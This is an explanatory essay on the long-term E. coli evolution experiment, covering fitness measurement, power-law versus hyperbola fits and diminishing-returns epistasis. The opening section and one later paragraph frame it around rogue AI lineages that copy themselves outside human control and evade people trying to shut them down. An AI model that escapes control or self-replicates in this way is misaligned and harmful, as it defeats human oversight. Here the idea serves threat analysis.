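# Diminishing returns in long-term evolution experiments, and whether rogue AI lineages would plateau

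## The E. coli experiment and the question it raises about rogue AI

The long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) is a laboratory study of evolution as it happens. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain, and researchers have kept them growing under the same conditions ever since. The bacteria adapted to their flasks quickly at first and then more and more slowly. That slowdown raises the question of whether AI agents that copied themselves outside human control would keep improving or would level off, as evolving bacteria seem to.

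A rogue AI lineage is a rogue AI agent together with its copies and their modified descendants. Evolution by natural selection needs only things that copy themselves, with copies that sometimes differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make. A rogue AI lineage could meet those conditions, and no record of self-copying AI compares with the nearly four decades of measurements on bacteria. But bacteria change by random mutation, whereas an AI agent might alter itself on purpose, which could let its lineage keep improving after random changes would have stopped helping. The agent might also be unable to change its weights, the learned numbers that make up its underlying model, in which case its lineage could plateau sooner.

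### Twelve flasks

Each population lives in 10 millilitres of liquid made to an exact recipe. The bacteria feed on glucose, which is scarce by the standards of microbiology (25 micrograms per millilitre) and is the only thing that limits how many cells the flask can hold. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the culture into fresh medium. The population drops from about 500 million cells to about 5 million, then grows back until the glucose runs out. Hundredfold growth takes log₂ 100 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.64 generations a day.

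In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski explains why he kept glucose low. In a rich medium, cells secrete by-products that other cells can live on, and two types may then coexist because each does better when it is rare. Which type was fitter would depend on which was more common at the time, and Lenski wanted a single number for fitness. Low glucose keeps both cells and by-products sparse. This worked only in part, since most of the populations have shown some of these interactions at some point, though the effects are usually small compared with the total fitness gain over the ancestor.

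Each population grew from a single cell, so all its variation comes from new mutations, which arise independently in each flask. The bacteria do not exchange genes, because the ancestor carries no plasmids (small loops of DNA that can pass between cells) and no working viruses in its chromosome, and *E. coli* does not take up loose DNA from its surroundings. Each cell therefore inherits all its genes from one parent. The experiment has twelve populations because the incubators hold flasks in multiples of twelve. Comparing them lets researchers see which changes happen repeatedly and which happen once.

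Researchers also freeze samples, at first every 100 generations and later every 500. They can revive the frozen cells, so an ancestor from 1988 can compete in the same flask against its descendants from decades later. If a population becomes contaminated, they can restart it from its last good sample.

Lenski planned to stop at 2,000 generations, but the experiment continued and moved with him from the University of California, Irvine, to Michigan State University in 1992. The pandemic halted it for six months in 2020, according to *Evolution in Action*, Michigan State's timeline of the project. In June 2022, at 75,000 generations, it passed to Jeffrey Barrick, a former member of Lenski's laboratory, who revived the frozen populations at UT Austin. Barrick's group froze the 80,000-generation samples in August 2024. The Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* notes that two populations were 2,500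 and 500 generations behind the rest after past contamination.

Barrick has since taken a post at Michigan State and taken the bacteria back there. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* reports that the experiment restarted there on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, and that the 82,500-generation samples were frozen in November 2025. If nothing has interrupted the transfers since, the bacteria had reached about 85,000 generations at the start of December 2026.

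### Mutation, selection and fixation

A mutation is a heritable change in a cell's DNA, often a copying error. Suppose one cell division in a thousand produces a mutation. Each day, the population in a flask grows from 5 million cells to 500 million, which takes 495 million divisions and produces about 495,000 new mutants. Most of these mutations are harmful or have no effect, but a few are beneficial.

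Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when some types reproduce faster than others because of inherited differences. Suppose two types start the day in equal numbers, and one doubles seven times while the other doubles six times. Each founder of the faster type leaves 128 descendants and each founder of the slower type leaves 64, so the faster type now makes up two-thirds of the flask. The transfer takes a random sample, which roughly preserves that share, and after another day of growth at the same rates the faster type makes up about four-fifths.

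A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. With the same lead of one doubling a day, a mutant that starts as one cell among 5 million needs about 22 days to become half the population, and about as long again to replace the rest. Many helpful mutations are lost before they reach fixation. A mutant born in the last round of division before a transfer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the drop that goes into the new flask.

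### Measuring fitness by competition

Relative fitness is the growth of one type divided by the growth of a competitor in the same flask, with the ancestor's fitness set at 1. To measure it, researchers need to tell the competitors apart. The ancestral strain cannot feed on the sugar arabinose. Before the experiment began, Lenski isolated a mutant that could, and confirmed that the two strains grew equally well in the experimental medium, which contains no arabinose. Six populations descend from each strain. On an indicator plate, cells that cannot use arabinose form red colonies and cells that can use it form white ones. Researchers can therefore compete an evolved population of one colour against the ancestor of the other and tell them apart.

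The researcher revives both competitors from the freezer and grows them separately for at least one daily cycle, so that they start in the same condition. Then the two go into one flask in equal volumes. A sample spread on a plate gives the starting numbers, and another sample a day later gives the final ones. Say the first plate has 100 red colonies, from the evolved type, and 100 white ones, from the ancestor. The second sample, which the researcher dilutes a hundred times further to allow for the day's growth, gives 160 red and 40 white. The evolved type has multiplied 160-fold, which is 7.32 doublings, and the ancestor 40-fold, which is 5.32 doublings. Relative fitness is the ratio:

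*w* = ln(160) / ln(40) = 7.32 / 5.32 ≈ 1.38

Here, "38% fitter" means that the evolved type grew 38% faster. It left four times as many descendants, so a fitness advantage that looks modest can correspond to a large difference in numbers.

Another measure is the selection coefficient, which McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, describes as the natural logarithm of the change in the ratio between the two types, divided by the number of generations. In the example, the ratio went from 1 to 4 over 6.64 generations, which gives 0.21. The same two plates yield an advantage of 0.38 or 0.21, depending on the formula. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, warn that the choice among common fitness measures can affect the conclusions of competition experiments, so percentages from different laboratories are not automatically comparable.

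Head-to-head competition has two advantages over timing each type's growth separately. It covers the whole daily cycle, including the delay before growth starts and the hours after the glucose runs out. And a badly washed flask or a warm spot in the incubator affects both competitors equally.

The method works poorly when the difference in fitness is large. At a relative fitness of 1.7, a plate with 200 colonies would have only about 21 ancestral ones after a day's competition, and probably none after three days. For late generations, researchers often use an evolved strain as the reference competitor instead of the ancestor. This assumes that fitness is transitive: if C beats B and B beats A, then C should beat A, and by the amount the other two results imply. Paquin and Adams reported an exception in yeast in 1983. A late strain had displaced an earlier one, which had displaced the ancestor,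 yet the late strain lost to the ancestor. In 2002, De Visser and Lenski looked for similar exceptions in one LTEE population, using samples from 21 time points, and their results were consistent with transitivity.

### Why mutations do not simply add up

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are already present. If two mutations each raise fitness by 10% on their own and their effects are independent, a cell with both has a fitness of 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21. If its fitness is only 1.15, the second mutation has added about 4.5% to a cell that already had the first. Biologists call it diminishing-returns epistasis when a beneficial mutation helps less the fitter its carrier already is. This is one of the main explanations for the slowdown.

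Clonal interference is a different obstacle, and it arises because the bacteria don't exchange genes. Suppose one cell gets a mutation that raises its fitness by 5% and another gets one that raises it by 8%. No descendant can inherit both by mating, so the two lineages compete. The 8% lineage will probably win, and the 5% mutation is lost unless it arises again in the winning line. The competition also slows the winner. An 8% advantage over unmutated cells would take a lineage from 1% of the flask to 99% in about 25 days, but its advantage over the 5% lineage is under 3%, so the same rise takes about 70 days.

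### What happened in the flasks

In the first 2,000 generations or so, mutations of large effect swept through the populations and fitness climbed in steps. Improvement then slowed substantially. By 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor (Lenski, 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*), and any two populations usually differed by only a few per cent.

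In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 competitions to test whether fitness was still rising. They tested nine populations with samples from 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations, leaving out three that the standard assay could no longer measure. Average fitness rose in all nine, by a mean of 5.1% over the 20,000 generations. That is about 2.5% per 10,000 generations, compared with an average of about 11% per 10,000 over the experiment's first 50,000. A curve with no upper limit also fit the gains better than one with a limit.

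After about 31,000 generations, one population unexpectedly began to feed on citrate, which is in the medium only to help the cells obtain iron. None of the other eleven had done so by 75,000 generations. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), several branches with different mutations also often lived side by side for long periods, although Lenski's group had expected each successful mutation to drive its competitors extinct.

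### Slowing, stopping and ceasing to matter

People who say that evolution shows diminishing returns may mean that gains slow down, that gains stop, or that further gains no longer matter in competition. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A population's fitness gains can keep shrinking without its fitness reaching a plateau, a level that it approaches but does not pass. If a population gains 10 points of fitness in its first period, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, its total gain approaches 20 but never passes it. If a second population's gain in each period is 10 divided by the number of the period, it gains 10, then 5, then about 3.3, then 2.5. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total passes 29 after ten periods and has no upper limit. The two populations have the same gains in the first two periods, so data from those periods alone couldn't show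 which one would plateau.

Fitness gains in the LTEE have slowed but have not been shown to stop. *What We’ve Learned about Evolution from the LTEE*, from the researchers who run the experiment, concludes that fitness may keep rising indefinitely at a falling pace. No finite set of measurements can prove this, since a limit might lie beyond the last sample. But measurements over a shorter period can also suggest that fitness has stopped rising when it has not. All nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested gained significantly over 20,000 generations, yet three of them showed no statistically significant gain in one of the two 10,000-generation intervals.

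Small fitness gains still decide which lineage survives in an LTEE flask, even though they are barely visible on a chart of fitness since 1988. A type that is 1% fitter than the rest goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 200 days. With the 5.1% advantage that the populations gained between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, this would take about 40 days.

A beneficial mutation seems to have spread recently through one of the experiment's populations. In the news feed of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (2025), Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Texas, describes a population that should have formed only white colonies. At 80,000 generations, a plate had one red colony among about a hundred white ones. At 80,500 generations about half the colonies were red, and at 80,767 all 54 were. Morton first suspected contamination, but DNA sequencing showed that the red cells belonged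 to the population and that their colour marker had mutated back to its original form. The marker gives no advantage in the flask, so it presumably spread alongside a mutation that did. Going from one in a hundred to half in 500 generations requires an advantage of only about 1.3%. The counts are too small to give a precise figure, but the rise from about half to all in the next 267 generations suggests that the advantage was larger.

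Advantages stop mattering below a threshold that depends partly on population size, not on how flat the fitness curve looks. McDonald gives the rule of thumb that selection is ineffective when the population size multiplied by the advantage is less than 1. In a population of 100, chance determines whether a mutation with an advantage under 1% spreads. In a population of 5 million, the threshold is one part in 5 million, although clonal interference would eliminate most mutations with effects that small anyway.

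A rogue AI lineage would compete with other AI systems and with the people trying to shut it down. If its gains had slowed, it could still overtake defences that weren't improving. If its gains had stopped, it could remain dangerous if it was already beyond what the defenders could handle. A lineage that kept improving could stop being a threat if its opponents improved faster. Anyone reassured by the prospect of a plateau therefore needs to show that the curve flattens, and also to say how high the plateau would be and how strong the opposition is.

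## Competition assays and the shape of the fitness curve

By the mid-1990s the bacteria seemed to be nearing a limit. *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano 1995, first published in 1994) covered the experiment's first 10,000 generations. Mean fitness rose by 0.108 between generations 1,000 and 2,000, but by only 0.008 per 1,000 generations between generations 5,000 and 10,000. Lenski and Travisano fitted a hyperbola, which climbs steeply and then levels off towards a fixed height, to each population's fitness trajectory (its mean fitness plotted against generations). They concluded that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted.

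Lenski and Travisano also estimated that each population had already produced about 2 billion mutations, enough for every possible change of a single DNA letter to occur more than 100 times. If one such change could still have brought a large improvement, most populations would probably have acquired it. They inferred that further large gains either did not exist or needed several changes at once, because selection would remove the intermediate steps. They allowed that fitness might still be rising slowly.

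The populations' average fitness kept rising, from about 1.48 after 10,000 generations to about 1.70 after 50,000. That is a gain of roughly 0.0055 per 1,000 generations, not far below the rate that had looked like near-stasis in 1994.

### Whether the ancestor was a misleading yardstick

The slowdown might have been an artefact of how researchers measured it. The early fitness values came from competition with the ancestor, which measures progress accurately only if fitness is transitive. Suppose an evolved strain B is 30% fitter than the ancestor and a later strain C is 30% fitter than B. If fitness is transitive, C's fitness relative to the ancestor is 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. If C scored only 1.4 against the ancestor, a researcher who ran only that competition would infer a slowdown that had not happened.

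In *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI. Rejection of non-transitive interactions*, De Visser and Lenski (2002) tested whether fitness was transitive in one population. They took 21 samples, one every 1,000 generations from 0 to 20,000, and competed each against five clones: the ancestor and descendants from generations 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000. They ran each pairing three times, for a total of 315 competitions. If fitness is transitive, a fitter opponent lowers every sample's relative fitness by the same proportion, so the five curves of log fitness should be parallel.

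The curves were nearly parallel. The choice of sample and the choice of opponent together explained more than 93% of the variation in log fitness. Effects specific to particular pairings, which would indicate non-transitivity, explained less than 2%, an amount that could be due to chance. De Visser and Lenski also multiplied together the gains over four successive intervals of 5,000 generations. The product matched the total gain over the ancestor and fell far short of what the population would have gained at its initial pace, so the slowdown was real.

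That test covered one population and 20,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues later made a rougher check on nine populations at 60,000 generations. They measured fitness against an evolved clone and compared the results with the values they expected from earlier competitions against the ancestor. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.82, and neither was consistently higher.

Transitivity may still fail in other organisms. The best-known reported exception is a yeast strain that Paquin and Adams described in 1983 as losing to its own ancestor. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* disputes their interpretation. Paquin and Adams reported four successive takeovers in 245 generations, but even the strongest known beneficial mutation in those conditions, with an advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. Their strains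 were therefore probably rivals that lived at the same time, and the late strain probably did not descend from the earlier one. The newer study also reports a different case, in which non-transitivity did arise along a line of descent.

### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013), compared two formulas for the fitness trajectory. Each has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, which play different roles in the two formulas. In both, *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

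Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + *at* / (*t* + *b*)

Power law: *w* = (*bt* + 1)^*a*

In the hyperbola, *t* / (*t* + *b*) approaches 1 as the generations pass, so fitness approaches 1 + *a* and never exceeds it. The best fit to 50,000 generations of data had *a* = 0.7007 and *b* = 4,431. This puts the ceiling at about 1.70, with half of the total gain reached after 4,431 generations.

The power law has no upper limit. Its best fit had *a* = 0.0950 and *b* = 0.00515. Late in the experiment *bt* is much larger than 1, so each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by about 2^0.0950, or 1.07. The formula gives a fitness of 1.59 at 25,000 generations, 1.70 at 50,000 and 1.81 at 100,000. Reaching a fitness of 2 would take about 286,000 generations, or about 80 more years of daily transfers.

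The two curves differ in how quickly the gains shrink. Under the power law, the percentage gain per generation is roughly *a* divided by *t*, so doubling the elapsed time halves it. Under the hyperbola, the same doubling cuts the gain to little more than a quarter, which is fast enough to keep the total gain finite.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had measurements from up to 41 time points in each population. Both curves followed the averages closely, with correlations of 0.969 for the hyperbola and 0.986 for the power law. Treating the two formulas as equally likely at the start, they calculated posterior odds of about 30 million to one in favour of the power law. The comparison covers only these two formulas, so a third might do better.

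Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, because a curve can match the data it was fitted to and still fail to predict later data. De Visser and Lenski had called the hyperbola's fit to the first 20,000 generations excellent. Wiser and colleagues fitted both formulas to those generations alone and extended the curves to 50,000. The hyperbola underestimated the later measurements, while the power law predicted them accurately. A chart on the experiment's website, The LTEE, shows both forecasts beside the data. In separate competitions, nine populations gained an average of 3.0% in fitness between generations 40,000 and 50,000. The hyperbola that Wiser and colleagues had fitted to the whole data set implied a gain of only 0.8%, and the power law 2.1%.

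The power law also has some theoretical support, since a mathematical model that combines clonal interference with diminishing-returns epistasis produces a curve of the same form.

Wiser and colleagues extrapolated the unlimited curve to see whether it predicts impossible bacteria. After 2.5 billion generations, or about a million years of daily transfers, the formula gives a fitness of about 4.7. They put the corresponding doubling time at about 23 minutes, and some bacteria already grow that fast in ideal conditions. The calculation assumes that a formula fitted to 50,000 generations holds for 50,000 times as long, that conditions in the flask never change, and that useful mutations never run out. It shows that a curve without a ceiling need not produce absurd values on any timescale that matters, but it is not evidence that the bacteria would reach a fitness of 4.7.

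### Ten thousand more generations

The gap between the two forecasts widens with time, so Lenski and colleagues extended the test to 60,000 generations. To detect gains of 1% or 2%, they used a clone from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor as the opponent and let each competition run for three days. Twenty-one people carried out 42 rounds of 27 competitions, producing about 40 measurements for each population at each of three time points.

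Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola implied a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law implied 3.9%, but the measured gain was 5.1%. The hyperbola's estimate was far too low. Its ceiling was only 4.3% above its value at generation 40,000, so the populations gained about as much in those 20,000 generations as was possible under the hyperbola over any length of time.

The power law's prediction was also too low, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 30. If the law needs correcting, it should predict faster improvement. Measured fitness gains did not slow within the period, rising from 2.4% in the first 10,000 generations to 2.7% in the second. The power law implied a slight fall, from 2.1% to 1.7%, but random differences between populations were large enough to hide a change of that size.

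A second laboratory has since repeated some of the older measurements. In Barrick, Deatherage and Lenski's *A Test of the Repeatability of Measurements of Relative Fitness*, Barrick's group in Texas tested 30 samples from generations 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 against the ancestor. Their results correlated at 0.83 with those from Michigan. The average difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from −0.015 to 0.080, and the upper end is about as large as the entire gain from 40,000 to 60,000 generations. Any competent laboratory should therefore find the large early rise, but detecting the late gains requires one laboratory to test all the time points side by side.

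### Differences between populations

The curves describe average fitness, and individual populations vary around it. At each of the three late time points, the standard deviation of fitness among the nine populations was about 5%, after allowing for measurement error. The three fittest populations each time were the hypermutators, lineages whose mutation rate has risen greatly. Among the other six, the standard deviation was between 2.5% and 4%.

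One population, Ara+1, had a fitness at least 4% below that of any other at all three time points. It also gained only 2.5% over the 20,000 generations, the smallest gain of the nine. If every population were following the same curve at a different speed, the one furthest behind should have had the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues think that Ara+1's early mutations led it to a set of genotypes with fewer or smaller improvements available. They suspect a mobile piece of DNA that has inserted itself in many places in this population's genome, often disrupting genes, but they have not shown that it is the cause.

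Ara+1's gain over the whole period was statistically significant, so it had not reached a plateau either. But its history shows that a rising average can hide lineages with much poorer prospects. Even without Ara+1 and the hypermutators, the remaining five populations differed in fitness more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of 1% to 2%.

### Measuring fitness as a ratio or as a difference

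Fink and Manhart point out that measuring fitness as a ratio, as LTEE researchers do, could create a false trend. Evolved populations reach lower cell numbers than the ancestor on the same amount of glucose. So when equal numbers of both types share a flask, the glucose runs out after fewer doublings, and the ancestor grows less, which shrinks the ratio's denominator.

In the earlier example with red and white colonies, the evolved type doubled 7.32 times and the ancestor 5.32 times, which gave a ratio of 1.38 and a difference of two doublings. Suppose a later type uses up the glucose sooner, so it doubles 6.32 times and the ancestor 4.32 times. It still gains two doublings a day on the ancestor, but the ratio rises to 1.46. Fink and Manhart simulated a population in which the difference levelled off early while the ratio kept rising. If the same thing had happened in the LTEE, the endless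 rise in fitness could have been partly an effect of defining fitness as a ratio.

They checked by reanalysing 922 of the competitions from the 2013 data, measuring fitness both as a ratio (per generation) and as a difference (per daily cycle). The choice of measure affected the ranking of the populations at almost every time point, including which was the fittest overall. But the power law fitted better than the hyperbola on both measures. It also fitted better when they averaged the populations first, as a precaution because three populations drop out of the later data.

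However, the power law fit only slightly better on the per-generation measure, explaining 70.1% of the variation against 68.2% for the hyperbola. These percentages correspond to correlations of 0.837 and 0.826, well below the 0.986 and 0.969 that Wiser and colleagues reported. According to Fink and Manhart, Wiser's team fitted the curves to the separate populations but calculated the correlations against the average of all the populations. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so both curves looked more accurate than they were.

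Such a small lead can still produce very large odds, because the data set contains some 450 population averages. If they were all independent, 70.1% against 68.2% would by itself imply odds of about a million to one. But a population that is above the common curve at one time point tends to be above it at the next, so odds that assume independence are too high. The successful forecasts are better evidence for the power law than the odds are.

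### Other curves that fit the same data

The conclusion that fitness has no upper limit rests on a comparison of two formulas, and many others are possible. Fink and Manhart used a slightly different power law, *w* = 1 + (*bt*)^*a*, which puts the 1 outside the brackets. Its best fit has an exponent of about 0.30. It predicts a gain of about 5.2% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, which is closer to the measured 5.1% than the original power law's 3.9%, even though it was fitted only to data from the first 50,000 generations. The two power laws give similar values over those 50,000 generations, but at 2.5 billion generations the original gives a fitness of 4.7 and the newer version gives about 20.

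Two more curves pass through the original power law's values at 10,000 and 50,000 generations, which shows how loosely the data constrain the curve's shape. One is logarithmic, *w* = 1 + 0.152 ln(1 + *t*/518). It has no ceiling, but late in the run each doubling of time adds a fixed amount to fitness, whereas under a power law it would multiply fitness by a fixed factor. The other, *w* = 1 + 2*t*^0.365 / (*t*^0.365 + 97.4), has a third adjustable number and an arbitrary ceiling of 3.

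| Curve | Ceiling | Gain from 40,000 to 60,000 generations | Fitness at 2.5 billion generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (Wiser and colleagues) | 1.70 | 1.3% | 1.70 |
| Power law (Wiser and colleagues) | None | 3.9% | 4.7 |
| Power law (Fink and Manhart) | None | 5.2% | About 20 |
| Logarithmic curve | None | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Slow curve with a ceiling | 3 | 4.0% | 2.9 |
| Measured (Lenski and colleagues) | – | 5.1% | – |

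The curve with a ceiling of 3 predicts the measured gain as closely as the original power law does. The experiment has therefore ruled out a plateau near 1.70, the level the hyperbola implied, but it can't rule out a much higher one that the bacteria approach very slowly. Choosing between the last four curves in the table would require far more generations, far more precise measurements, or an independent theoretical reason to prefer one.

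More time will at least make the original power law and hyperbola easier to tell apart. At 100,000 generations, which the bacteria should reach around 2033 if the transfers continue without a break, the power law predicts a relative fitness of 1.81 and the hyperbola 1.67.

### The same slowdown in yeast

The slowdown also occurs in yeast, so it is not peculiar to one strain of *E. coli*. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) followed 205 populations in three environments. Yeast cells are much larger and more complex than bacteria, and some of the populations carried two copies of each chromosome, whereas *E. coli* has one. Fitness again rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and replicate populations followed the same pattern. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding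 and fission yeasts* (N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since compared budding yeast with a distant relative, fission yeast, after the same number of generations.

Ten thousand generations are enough to show that fitness gains slow, but probably too few to show whether fitness has a ceiling. At that point in the LTEE, the hyperbola gives a fitness of 1.49 and the power law 1.46, a difference of about 2%. Lenski and Travisano concluded at the same point that their bacteria had nearly finished improving. A yeast trajectory that looks flat after 10,000 generations could mislead in the same way.

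Slowing adaptation is common in microbes generally. *Epistasis and evolution*, a review of such experiments, describes it in bacteria, yeast and viruses that infect bacteria. Among closely related strains, a population's starting fitness is often the best predictor of how fast it will adapt, with the least fit improving fastest. Diminishing-returns epistasis would produce this pattern, but a slowing curve is weak evidence for it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several models with data from the LTEE's first 50,000 generations and found that the slowdown alone could barely distinguish between them. Even models in which mutations do not affect one another could reproduce the slowdown, for instance if the bacteria use up the most helpful mutations first.

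## Reconstructed genotypes and mutant libraries

Researchers can test for diminishing-returns epistasis more directly than with the fitness curve by putting one mutation into several strains of different fitness, known as genetic backgrounds. They then compete each altered strain against an otherwise identical strain without the mutation to measure the mutation's benefit in that background.

### The first five mutations in one population

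In *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population*, Khan and colleagues (2011) studied the first five mutations to reach fixation in one LTEE population. They built all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of these mutations, from the ancestor with none to the strain with all five, and measured the fitness of each. One mutation deletes genes for feeding on ribose, a sugar absent from the flasks. The other four lie in or near *topA*, which affects how DNA coils; *spoT*, which helps control the response to starvation; *glmUS*, which helps build the cell wall; and *pykF*, which is involved in using glucose.

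Blanquart and Bataillon (2015), in *Epistasis and the structure of fitness landscapes*, reprint the fitness values as natural logarithms. Logarithms are convenient because effects that multiply become effects that add. The *topA* mutation alone gives a log fitness of 0.136, which makes its carrier 14.6% fitter than the ancestor. The *spoT* mutation alone gives 0.103, or 10.8%. For a strain with both:

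Expected without epistasis: 0.136 + 0.103 = 0.239, or 27% fitter than the ancestor

Observed: 0.189, or 21% fitter

Epistasis: 0.189 − 0.239 = −0.050

The *spoT* mutation adds 10.8% to the ancestor's fitness but only 5.4% to the fitness of a strain that already has the *topA* mutation.

Across the 32 strains, the larger the benefit that Khan and colleagues expected from a combination of mutations, the further the measured fitness tended to fall short. Most of the mutations helped less in fitter strains, but the *pykF* mutation helped more. It raised the ancestor's fitness by only 0.3%, compared with 4.4% for a strain with the *topA* mutation. In the strain with all five mutations, this growing benefit nearly offset the losses from the others. Epistasis therefore reduced the five mutations' combined benefit only slightly, from the 33% expected if their effects were independent to 32%.

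Flynn, Cooper and colleagues (2013) report in *The Environment Affects Epistatic Interactions* that every step raised fitness in 86 of the 120 orders in which five mutations could accumulate. Sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another, was therefore uncommon in the medium where the bacteria had evolved.

Flynn and colleagues screened the five-mutation strain in 1,920 conditions and picked two chemicals with opposite effects on its advantage over the ancestor. That advantage was 30% in the usual medium, 50% with EGTA, which binds calcium and magnesium, and 12% with guanazole, which blocks an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. The five mutations can be added in 120 orders. Both chemicals reduced the number of orders in which every step raised fitness, to 43 with EGTA and 2 with guanazole. Diminishing returns remained clear with guanazole but were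 weak with EGTA, so their strength depends on the environment as well as on the genes.

### A bacterium with borrowed enzymes

In the same year as Khan's experiment, *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation* (Chou, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) reported a similar result in a very different bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*. This species can live on methanol, which it first turns into toxic formaldehyde. Chou and colleagues replaced its pathway for dealing with formaldehyde with one from another species, and the altered bacteria grew at a third of the normal rate. Eight populations then evolved for 600 generations, and their fitness rose by an average of 67%.

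The fittest strain had nine mutations. Chou and colleagues treated three of them separately and the other six as a single block, which gave 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each of the four units raised the ancestor's fitness by 10% to 51%. Three of the units, including the block, helped less in fitter backgrounds, apparently because all three relieved the same burden of making too much of the foreign enzymes. The benefit of the fourth, a mutation affecting the gene pair *pntAB*, did not decline in this way. None of the four was harmful in any background.

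Chou and colleagues combined their results with Khan's. Of the ten beneficial mutations, seven helped less in fitter strains and two helped more. These mutations were mostly in different genes. Mutations within one gene interact less predictably. In earlier work on an *E. coli* gene for antibiotic resistance, the same mutation often increased resistance in some versions of the gene and reduced it in others.

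### How the choice of measure can create epistasis

Two mutations can seem to interact or not, depending on how researchers combine their effects. Suppose a cell doubles six times a day, and each of two mutations adds one doubling. Each alone gives a fitness of 7/6 = 1.167, so multiplying the two gives an expected fitness of 1.361. But a cell with both mutations doubles eight times, so its fitness is only 8/6 = 1.333. The second mutation seems to show diminishing returns when measured as a ratio, even though it adds as many doublings as the first. Fink and Manhart's warning about fitness measures applies to epistasis as well as to fitness curves.

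The choice between multiplying and adding affects the five LTEE mutations too. Their measured combined gain is 32%. Multiplying their separate effects gives an expected gain of 33%, which implies weak negative epistasis, while adding them gives about 30%, which implies weak positive epistasis. *topA* and *spoT* show negative epistasis under either rule, since even adding their separate gains gives 25%, more than the measured 21%.

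The interactions that researchers find between mutations also depend on which trait they measure. For a malaria gene involved in drug resistance, Blanquart and Bataillon found quite different interactions when they measured growth at a fixed drug dose instead of the more common measure, how much drug the cells could tolerate. They recommend growth rates because these predict which mutants would spread.

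Measurement error can also create the appearance of diminishing returns. If chance errors on a few plates make a mutation look better than it is, the expected fitness of any combination that includes it will be too high, and the combination will seem to fall short. The mutations that look most beneficial will then also seem to fall furthest short in combination, even if none of them interact.

### Mutations that never evolved together

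Khan's five mutations spread one after another in the same population, so each had to help cells that already carried the earlier ones. Draghi and Plotkin (2013) warn that such mutations may show different epistasis from other sets. For example, the *pykF* mutation does little for the ancestor and probably spread only because the earlier mutations had made it useful. Sampling mutations this way leaves out those that would have been useless or harmful by the time they arose, so it probably understates how badly beneficial mutations can combine.

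Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues avoided this bias in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* (2016). They collected strains of the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans* that had each independently gained a beneficial mutation, then crossed them in pairs of similar fitness. The expected growth rate of a double mutant was the ancestor's rate plus the two separate gains. Double mutants grew faster than expected for only 3 of 42 pairs on a rich medium and none of 13 on a poor one. The shortfall was larger for mutations with larger benefits, and it remained after the team corrected for measurement error.

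Their method probably understated the shortfall. Each test colony grew from a mixture of spores that included both single mutants, and the fastest type usually determines how quickly a colony grows. The method would therefore often have missed a double mutant that was worse than its parents.

Other experiments support the general tendency but also show how often it fails:

- *Genetic Adaptation to Growth Under Laboratory Conditions* covers reconstructed strains of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Among those with several mutations, 34% were less fit than the separate effects implied and 9% were fitter. The other 57% were too close to the expected value to tell. All the combinations that did better than expected came from mutations that had evolved in the same strain, which fits Draghi and Plotkin's warning.
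- Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, combined yeast mutations from separate lineages. Several pairs fell short of the sum of their effects but still beat both single mutants. One pair was worse than the better of its two mutations alone, and another was worse than either.
- Aggeli, Li and Sherlock (2021), in *Changes in the distribution of fitness effects and adaptive mutational spectra*, looked at yeast that had gained a second beneficial mutation. Most pairs of genes were consistent with no epistasis, although the comparison was crude because it averaged different mutations in the same gene.

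The rest of the genome can also change how strongly two mutations interact. Wang, Díaz Arenas and colleagues (2012) put the same pair of mutations into several genetic backgrounds and found that the interaction was more negative in the fitter ones (*Genetic Background Affects Epistatic Interactions Between Two Beneficial Mutations*).

### Predicting improvement from starting fitness

A strain's starting fitness often predicts how fast it will adapt. In 2014, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues tested whether the genes behind that fitness also matter by evolving yeast from 64 closely related founders. The founders differed greatly in how fast they adapted, and less fit ones generally improved faster. When the researchers sequenced 105 evolved clones, they found no significant link between a founder's genotype and the genes that later mutated. They also put some of the new mutations into different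 founders and found consistent diminishing returns. These mutations affected many processes in the cell, but they seemed to influence one another mainly through their overall effect on fitness.

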